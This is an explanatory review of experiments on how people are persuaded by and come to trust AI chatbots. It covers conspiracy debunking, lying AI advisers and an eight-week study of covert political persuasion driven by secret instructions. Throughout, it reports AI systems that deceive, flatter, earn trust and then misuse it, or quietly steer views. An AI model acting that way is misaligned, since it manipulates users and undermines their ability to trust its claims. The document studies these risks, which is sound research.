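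GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, mostly refused to argue for the theory. It complied in only about a fifth of the conversations in which it was instructed to, and people who talked to it under those instructions ended up believing the theory 14 points less. The truth had an advantage here because of how OpenAI had built the model, so that advantage did not depend on listeners noticing falsehoods.

The truth did have some advantages that depended on listeners. In the first study, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues also asked some participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would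 post against it by 22. Promotion raised the share who would post in favour by less than 9 points with every model. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong could hurt their reputation, than about what they believe privately. This would fit Mercier's emphasis on reputation, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

After the model without safeguards had promoted a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and another AI then rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. Because the correction combined a warning about the first source with new arguments from a second, it is unclear which of the two changed people's minds. Outside an experiment, people rarely get a correction straight after being misled.

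### Verdicts with and without reasons

A chatbot can also tell people whether a claim is true without giving reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and showed them an AI's verdict. People could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a one- or two-sentence explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong. For example, the AI said it was true that Planned Parenthood, an American abortion provider, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and explained that the organization was launching a nationwide bus tour.

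In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, about 70% of the combined effect came from the verdict alone.

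People who shifted their beliefs after seeing a verdict without an explanation had no reasons to evaluate, so they must have been deferring to the AI, or at least treating its verdict as some evidence. This is the clearest sign of trust in the source in any of these experiments. People who trusted AI more also shifted further after wrong verdicts without explanations, and adding explanations did not reliably change this pattern. The explanations came from GPT-3, a much older model that wrote only a sentence or two, so an explanation from a current model might well have more effect.

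Danry and colleagues also found that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This could happen even if lies are not inherently more convincing. People often have a rough idea of whether a headline is true, so an honest verdict that agrees with them leaves less room for their ratings to change.

People showed some ability to notice when an explanation didn't support the AI's verdict, even though they could not easily tell whether the explanation itself was true. They believed false headlines about a third of a point less when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if true than when it would have. For true headlines, the effect was about as large but could have been due to chance.

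### Reasoning from facts taken on trust

The experiments show that facts persuade people, but not that people check them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Few people could have looked up 37 claims during a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

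Most participants must therefore have taken the facts on trust, even if they thought hard about what followed from them. They were like Andy in Sperber and colleagues' example, who reasons soundly about Steve's trips to New York but reaches a false conclusion if Barbara invented the trips.

Argument and trust can therefore work together, as a simple model shows:

change in belief = number of claims × effect of each claim if the listener were sure of it × how far the listener trusts it

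Suppose a chatbot makes 12 claims, each of which would move a listener by one point if she were sure it was true. If she trusts the chatbot enough to give each claim 80% of its full weight, she moves by 9.6 points. At 40%, she moves by 4.8. If the chatbot makes no claims, she doesn't move at all, however much she trusts it. *Just the facts* tested a similar case, in which a chatbot that presented no counterevidence failed to change beliefs. This result shows that evidence was necessary, but trust in the chatbot may have been necessary too.

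Costello and colleagues' 2026 results fit this model. People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued, by about 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. Frequent AI users moved less. These are correlations, and people who trust AI more may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

The model assumes that people weigh each claim, but people may only notice that there are many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between three explanations of why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little to the case. More claims might improve the chance that a particular listener finds one of them important. Or people might use the number of claims as a cue, following the rule of thumb Chaiken described, that a long list of reasons means a strong case. In the first two explanations people respond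 to the content of the claims, while in the third a list of impressive but irrelevant facts would persuade them just as well.

Some evidence suggests that the content of a chatbot's arguments matters. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, it became much less persuasive at promoting theories, even though conversations contained about as many claims bearing on the theory as before (12.0 on average, compared with 12.6). If only the number of claims mattered, GPT-4o should have remained about as persuasive. The comparison is rough because the averages include conversations in which GPT-4o debunked theories, and some claims in the other conversations may have counted against the theory it was supposed to promote.

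The follow-up to Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments also slightly supports the view that chatbots persuade by argument. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that opinions based on cues fade faster than those based on arguments. If the AI had persuaded people more than humans did because it produced facts faster than anyone could think about them, its effect should have faded faster than the humans'. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI had kept at least as large a share. But little of either effect remained, and the humans' was too small to distinguish from zero.

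There is also some evidence that people respond to cues about the source. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI answers that varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. A confident tone adds no reasons, so its effect comes from what people infer about the source. The effect of detail is harder to interpret because the detailed answers contained more facts, statistics and citations, which people could have taken as evidence or as signs of expertise.

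### An experiment that could separate facts from their number

A better test would vary the number of claims separately from their relevance. A chatbot could argue for allowing imports of prescription drugs, a policy on which few people have strong views. One group of participants would hear four relevant claims, such as how much cheaper the drugs are abroad. A second group would hear twelve relevant claims. A third would hear the same four as the first group, plus eight that are just as precise but irrelevant, such as the year a drug company was founded or how many people work in its head office. All the conversations would have the same length and speed. The table gives invented results for the two explanations.

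| What the chatbot says | Change in support if people weigh the claims | Change if they go by the number |
|---|---|---|
| Four relevant claims | 6 points | 6 points |
| Twelve relevant claims | 10 points | 10 points |
| Four relevant and eight irrelevant claims | 6 points | 10 points |

A result of 8 points for the third group would suggest that about half of the gain from adding claims came from their number. But the irrelevant claims might irritate people or make the chatbot look foolish, which would hide the effect of number. The researchers could check for this by later telling everyone who had heard twelve relevant claims that four of them were false. Half of these people would lose the four most important claims, and the other half the four least important. People who had weighed the claims should change their minds back further after losing the important ones, while people who had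 gone by the number should change back by the same amount in either case.

Neither step would show how much people were relying on the chatbot's word. To measure that, the researchers could tell some participants at the start that 95% of the chatbot's claims are accurate and tell others that only 60% are, while keeping the conversations the same. If people take its facts on trust, the second group should change their beliefs less, even if everyone weighs the claims carefully. If both groups changed their beliefs equally, it would mean that what people heard about the chatbot's accuracy didn't affect how much weight they gave its facts.

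## Whether trust in AI follows its accuracy

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen a computer program make a mistake tended to avoid it afterwards, which they called "algorithm aversion". In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for a program's judgement over a person's.

Those programs gave numbers or short recommendations. A chatbot can also give arguments for its answers, and a good argument might make people overlook a record of mistakes. A rule such as "the chatbot is usually right" is safe only if people who follow it rely on the chatbot less once it starts making mistakes. Psychologists use "calibration" to mean the match between how much people rely on a source and how often it is right.

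### An adviser that is wrong four times in a row

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured calibration in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when a person in a canoe on the pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water. It goes down, but only 19% of people in a trial run got this right.

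Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was really a language model. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, so the researchers could see how its record affected how well it could change someone's mind.

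In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about, the adviser changed their answer 95% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong on all of them. Jones and colleagues assumed that someone with confidence *c* in an answer would switch by chance (1 − *c*)/2 of the time, which came to about 40% here. So the students adjusted to the adviser's record, but an adviser that had been wrong all four times still persuaded them more often than chance would explain.

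These students knew the adviser was bad, rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the adviser that had always been right. They could have used its advice by choosing the opposite answer, since each question had only two answers and the adviser always picked the wrong one. But they couldn't tell why it was wrong, and thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely.

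The second experiment was the same, except that its 128 students never found out whether they or the adviser had been right. Students changed their answer in response to the adviser 90% of the time if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong.

### Talking people out of correct answers

Students who barely believed their own answer may have had little reason to defend it. In the third experiment, the fifth question was therefore one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Some students had conversations, while others saw only a hint, a one-line message in which an AI assistant stated an answer without giving a reason. The table shows how often students gave up their correct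 answer.

| | AI had always been right before | AI had always been wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback relied far more on an adviser with a good record. Without feedback, students relied slightly more on the adviser that had always been wrong than on the one that had always been right, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Overall, conversations changed 42% of answers and hints changed 17%.

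On Jones and colleagues' main measure, a good record mattered about as much for hints as for conversation. They had expected it to matter more in conversation, where people could build up trust in the adviser. The students may simply have learned how reliable a cue the AI's answer was, while the arguments persuaded them separately.

Feedback on whether an adviser had been right protected students from a bad adviser, but made them more likely to follow a good one when it went wrong. After an adviser had been right four times, it persuaded 67% of students who had seen its record confirmed to give up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. This resembles, on a small scale, an AI earning trust and then misusing it.

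Students who got no feedback also failed to learn from falsehoods they had resisted. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time if it argued for the wrong one. Yet those who had faced four false arguments were no warier of the adviser in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Nguyen defends imperfect rules on the assumption that people revise them after noticing mistakes, which these students seem not to have done.

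Across the four experiments, false arguments worked about as well as true ones on people who were 50% confident in their answer. On people who were 90% confident, true arguments succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than false ones. But confidence gives limited protection, because participants were at least 90% sure of only about a fifth of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

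### AI advisers and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either a newer model, GPT-5, or another participant, whom the researchers had told which answer to argue for. Everyone who received advice got feedback. Across all the conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. The AI already had this advantage in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record.

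Jones and colleagues did not tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one. Those who talked to a human guessed no better than chance, and the ones who took the human for an AI were about as hard to persuade as the rest. The high recognition rate therefore doesn't show that people followed the AI because it was an AI.

The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers'. When the AI argued for a right answer, it rarely supported it with false statements. Human advisers did so in 35% of such conversations, for instance by claiming that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". The human advisers were members of the public who often didn't know the subject, so the 65% is a poor guide to how far people would follow a human expert.

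A good record made the AI more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The humans may have got less credit for being right because their explanations were bad. People may also expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its record as a better guide to its next answer.

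In all four experiments, people relied heavily on the AI from the start and reduced their reliance only when feedback showed that it had been wrong. In the fourth experiment, four correct answers in a row raised the AI's success rate from 83% to 90%, which was not a reliable increase. A fairer comparison, adjusted for how often the AI was arguing for the truth, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, but this result was weaker in a further check. Participants gave the AI most of their trust in the first few minutes, whereas the argument about a trusted adviser concerns an AI that builds trust over a long time.

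The experiments lasted a single session, offered no reward for accuracy, and mostly used questions that nobody had strong feelings about. People might be more careful with their own money or health.

### Flattery, warmth and enjoying thought

Jones and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that were associated with persuasion. The odds that the AI would persuade a participant were about 2.5 times higher if it flattered them in its first message. The researchers allowed for how the participant had opened the conversation, but they did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

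In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade. The AI's success rate was about four percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait. Participants who said they knew about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. In Italy, Carrillo and colleagues found that people who enjoyed effortful thinking reported changing their minds more. But their participants discussed social issues and judged their own change of opinion, whereas Jones and colleagues recorded which answer people chose.

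In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) randomly varied how friendly a chatbot was. They asked 407 people in Britain to decide whether an invented city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. The chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It was warm with some participants, praising their questions and using emojis, and for some it personalised its explanations with analogies from their work or hobbies.

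Warmth and personalisation each made the chatbot less persuasive when used on its own. People's confidence in the experts fell by about seven points less, out of 100, than with a chatbot that used neither. A chatbot that used both was about as persuasive as one that used neither. Neither feature, alone or combined, detectably changed what people decided. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

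These results cast some doubt on the idea that flattery causes people to give in, since openings like "Great question" did not help the chatbot. They don't show that people made worse decisions, because the budget had no correct answer. No one heard the same objections from a person, so it is unclear how many people were deferring to the AI and how many found the objections reasonable.

A conversational style, which is a different sort of friendliness, may have more effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked what they thought was a new AI health assistant a question. It gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant wrote more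 conversationally. Sundar's explanation is that a conversational answer seems made for the user's question, which is close to one of Maynard's reasons why people might not discount a chatbot's fluency.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The psychologists Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, who solved seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer 10.

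Some participants could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. On each puzzle, the researchers had secretly set it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

These averages cover all the puzzles, but people opened the chatbot on only about half of them. If they solved 45.8% of the puzzles they tackled alone, they must have solved only about 19% of those on which they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

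People who consulted the chatbot in this experiment followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time and its right ones 92.7% of the time. Across all three experiments, they followed 73.2% of the wrong answers, rejected 19.7% and solved the puzzle, and rejected the other 7.1% but still got it wrong. These percentages exaggerate the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same answer without it. People with no chatbot also answered incorrectly more than half the time. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

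Access to a chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than others.

Some people resisted wrong answers much better than others. Shaw and Nave estimated the odds that someone would follow a wrong answer rather than reject it and solve the puzzle. These odds were more than four times higher for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. They were less than half as high for each additional standard deviation of enjoyment of thinking, and lower still for the same increase in reasoning ability. These are correlations, but the one for enjoyment of thinking agrees with the result from Jones and colleagues.

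### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines how having an AI available affects people's willingness to decline questions they can't answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model they used nearly always answered incorrectly.

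In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 3%. Across the conditions that didn't pay for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. The AI group attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some people away from correct answers. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

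In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search engines. People declined to answer just as rarely as when they had to request the AI's answer. So an AI's answer can affect people even when they didn't choose to consult it.

### Feedback, payment and checking

Feedback is the remedy with the best evidence. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, it cut the success of the adviser that was always wrong from 48% to 21%. But the feedback came immediately, in every case, from a source participants had no reason to doubt. Someone who asks a chatbot for career advice may wait years to see how things turn out, and still not know whether the advice made the difference. Many questions about history or politics will never be settled.

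In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

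Even so, a wrong chatbot lowered scores at least as much in the paid group as in the unpaid group. The paid group solved 64% of puzzles without a chatbot and 46% with one set to be wrong, while the unpaid group solved 42% and 31%. Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles generally, which explains much of the improvement. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback.

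Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of paying participants for accuracy without giving them feedback. Participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and could decline to answer with no effect on their pay. The table shows the results of the experiment in which participants got a reminder of these rules before every question.

| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
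|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI less and did somewhat better, but they remained far less accurate than people without AI. At these rates, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, while someone without it would lose about three cents. The sums were small, and larger ones might have more effect.

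Liao and Sundar showed some participants only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the assistant's answer, and some of them had to press it. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice pressed it.

People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, so the compulsory button provides better evidence that checking works. But all the information in this experiment was false, so a tool that lowered trust in everything would have looked just as successful. A fuller test would also include true answers and measure whether checking raised trust in them.

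Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports Nave's view that a good AI system should help people when it is right without harming them when it is wrong. The article suggests showing people when the AI is uncertain and prompting them to think before they accept an answer. Shaw and Nave's experiments didn't test either idea, and Liao and Sundar's icon failed, which suggests that a small, general reminder is not enough of a warning. Developers can also reduce the errors that reach people, for example by restricting a model to accurate claims.

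### Whether it is rational to follow a source that is usually right

One could argue that these participants were sensible to defer. People have used chatbots that are right most of the time, so it is reasonable to expect the next one to be similar. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy.

Their own results support this reply more than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. If the chatbot is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, and people use it as they did in the first experiment, their average accuracy is:

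71.0% × *p* + 31.5% × (1 − *p*)

People solved 45.8% of the puzzles alone. On average, they would solve more with a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time. They would solve about 51% with a chatbot that was right half the time, and about 69% with one that was right 95% of the time.

People can also lose by deferring too little. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which people gave too much weight to their own judgement and so gained less from good advisers than they could have. They seemed to accept that an adviser generally knew more than they did, but to treat too many cases as exceptions. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who could consult the chatbot left it closed on nearly half of the puzzles, including those on which it would have given the right answer.

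Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Newer models often answered all but the hardest film questions correctly, so someone who expected the AI to be right about three-quarters of the time, and was 76% confident as a result, may have had a fair idea of what such systems can do. An experiment with a deliberately wrong AI can measure how much people lose when a reasonable expectation turns out to be false, but it can't show that the expectation was unreasonable.

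This defence is weaker for people who have seen the AI fail. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students knew that the adviser had been wrong four times out of four. An adviser that was right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent, would be wrong four times in a row once in 10,000 cases. The students therefore had good evidence that this wasn't a normal, reliable adviser, yet it still changed their answer 61% of the time. Even a record of only correct answers can't rule out a hidden aim on one subject, as the Bayes example showed.

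To find out whether people rely on real chatbots too much, researchers would need to test them with an AI that makes mistakes about as often as real chatbots do, on the same kinds of question, and see whether they rely on it less on the subjects where it is weaker. None of these experiments did this. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

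Feedback might also work less well with a more accurate AI. Participants in these experiments saw mistakes within minutes because the researchers had made them common. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, a user who carefully checks 50 of its answers has a 36% chance of finding no mistakes.

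## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to everyday life

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers choose a subject and pay people to discuss it with a chatbot whose only task is to change their minds. In everyday life, people choose the subject, can stop reading whenever they like, and mostly want help with something else. Researchers have long found that persuasion works better in experiments than in everyday life, and the same may be true of persuasion by chatbots.

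### Voters in three elections

The results that caused the most alarm came from real election campaigns. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a *Nature* study by David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,300 people exchanged messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. When the chatbots focused on policy, the one for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The one for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

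The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points before the 2025 national elections, in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, that conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had effects of 10 points or more. The measure's lack of a party label may have helped, as in Kalla and Broockman's results, but that can't explain the effects in Canada and Poland, where the candidates had parties.

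About a third of the 3.9-point effect, or 1.3 points, remained when the researchers contacted participants again a month later. That could still decide a close election if it applied to every voter. But the participants had all agreed to exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot about a candidate. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so it did not need to hide its purpose to be effective.

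### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

A campaign deciding whether to use chatbots needs to compare them with its existing methods. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 5,198 people whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that they should. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing good students who couldn't afford college. Both methods raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model did no better than real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

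Later models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of its two experiments, conversations raised support for lower college fees by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 points for an advertisement. Conversations against a higher minimum wage moved people by about 14 points, compared with about 6 for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers used an adjusted result from their earlier study instead. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

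These experiments also complicate the finding that chatbots persuade by supplying facts. Instructing the chatbots to focus on information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. Across all the conversations, larger changes of opinion were associated with suggesting something the person could do, such as signing a petition, but not with heavier use of sources and numbers. The chatbots may have made such suggestions mainly to people who were already changing their minds, so this association does not show that the suggestions worked.

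People in these experiments had to watch the advertisement or talk to the chatbot, so the results compare how persuasive the two are once they have someone's attention. In everyday life, a campaign also has to get that attention.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that persuasion takes two steps. People must first receive a message, and then accept it. The average effect on a population is roughly:

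share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

An experiment usually measures only how much a message persuades the people who receive it, because the researchers make sure that everyone does. Outside an experiment, few people may make time for a persuasive conversation, as Mercier expected.

Chen and colleagues tested whether persuasion carries over to everyday life in 2025 by running an advertisement on Meta's social networks that offered people a dollar to talk to their chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If each conversation had the lasting effect of 5 percentage points found in the experiment, the campaign would have persuaded about four people.

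The same researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with about $100 for video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on their assumptions that chatbots would work as well outside the experiment as in it, and that video advertisements would be only 1% as effective outside it. The 12 experts they consulted gave a median estimate of 14% for the advertisements, and the lowest estimate was 1%. At 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

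People may also prefer chatbots that agree with them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,982 people discussed politics with a chatbot that represented either their own party or the other one. They were most satisfied, and most willing to have a similar discussion again, when the chatbot was on their side and agreed with them. In everyday life, where people can choose their conversations, they will probably avoid the ones that would change their minds.

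Records of real conversations suggest that people seldom discuss politics with chatbots. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in only about one in 10,000 conversations.

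### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A company that controls a chatbot can have it bring up politics without being asked. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and many people noticed. A company could instead tell its chatbot to raise a subject only when it fit the conversation, and to do so gently.

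Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment to test whether AI persuasion carries over to everyday life. They built their own chatbot service with web search, images and voice, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences, so that the new one could use it from the start.

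Participants first used the service for four weeks and were paid for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any topic.

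- **Quiet persuasion (1,422 people).** The chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to mention the policy only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences.
- **No persuasion (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions.
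- **One open conversation (632 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions during the eight weeks. In the final survey, a separate chatbot then argued directly against the participant's view of basic income.

The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both parties have supported similar ideas, and it relates to many everyday subjects. In an earlier test on 1,000 other people, a single conversation with either model substantially changed opinions on it.

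The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. The first three rows show how far participants moved towards the side the chatbot argued for. The last two show how much more they felt that the chatbot was persuading them or was biased, compared with the group without persuasion.

| | Quiet persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
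| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| "Trying to persuade me" | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
| "Biased" | 0.12 standard deviations | 1.28 standard deviations |

The effect of quiet persuasion was barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069 standard deviations. The seven weekly surveys before the final one showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building.

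An effect of one percentage point is small compared with that of an open conversation, but not by the standards of political persuasion. Velez and colleagues compare the overall effect to that of campaign advertisements. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate for the effect of campaign contact late in a general election was 0.13 points. However, the true effect on support for the monthly payment could be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and it is harder to change people's minds about candidates than about basic income.

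### Why quiet persuasion had so little effect

Many people in the first group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of their conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary, and suggestions on the home page for conversations about money and the economy. This raised the share to 60% by the end.

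Even when basic income came up, the chatbot did not always argue for its assigned side. When it was assigned to oppose basic income, it often began with the policy's benefits. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued for its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person in eight weeks.

Low exposure explains only a factor of about two in the gap. The remaining factor of about five arose because the arguments people received changed their minds less than an open conversation did. Among people who answered the final survey, the secret instructions raised the share who received an argument by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had been as persuasive as the open conversation, whose effect was 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect would have been about half that, or 0.18, but it was 0.034. The effect on people who received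 an argument was therefore about 0.068, roughly a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

Some of that weakness may be because the effect fades over time. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but a mention of basic income could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had a suitable conversation within 24 hours of the survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. These people were not a random group, so the estimate is rough.

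The mentions of basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition, and participants had usually come to discuss something else. If chatbots persuade mainly by giving a lot of information, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, brief asides would probably persuade less because they leave little room for it.

An earlier test by the researchers suggests that hidden persuasion can work on people who are actually discussing the subject. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It secretly argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of hidden persuasion on basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later and was no longer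 detectable by nine weeks.

### What users noticed

People exposed to quiet persuasion rated the chatbot as slightly more biased, and slightly more inclined to persuade them, than people who were not exposed to it. Velez and colleagues report these as average ratings, not as the number of people who noticed. The average rating for "trying to persuade me" was 0.13 points higher out of five, the same difference as if 13 people in 100 had raised their rating by one point and the rest had kept theirs the same.

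Participants in this group were also a little less willing to recommend the service or keep using it. All these differences only just reached statistical significance. The group trusted the service as much as other participants did and used it about as often. Velez and colleagues conclude that companies risk losing users if they try this, but the results also show a chatbot can argue against people's views for eight weeks without a measurable loss of trust.

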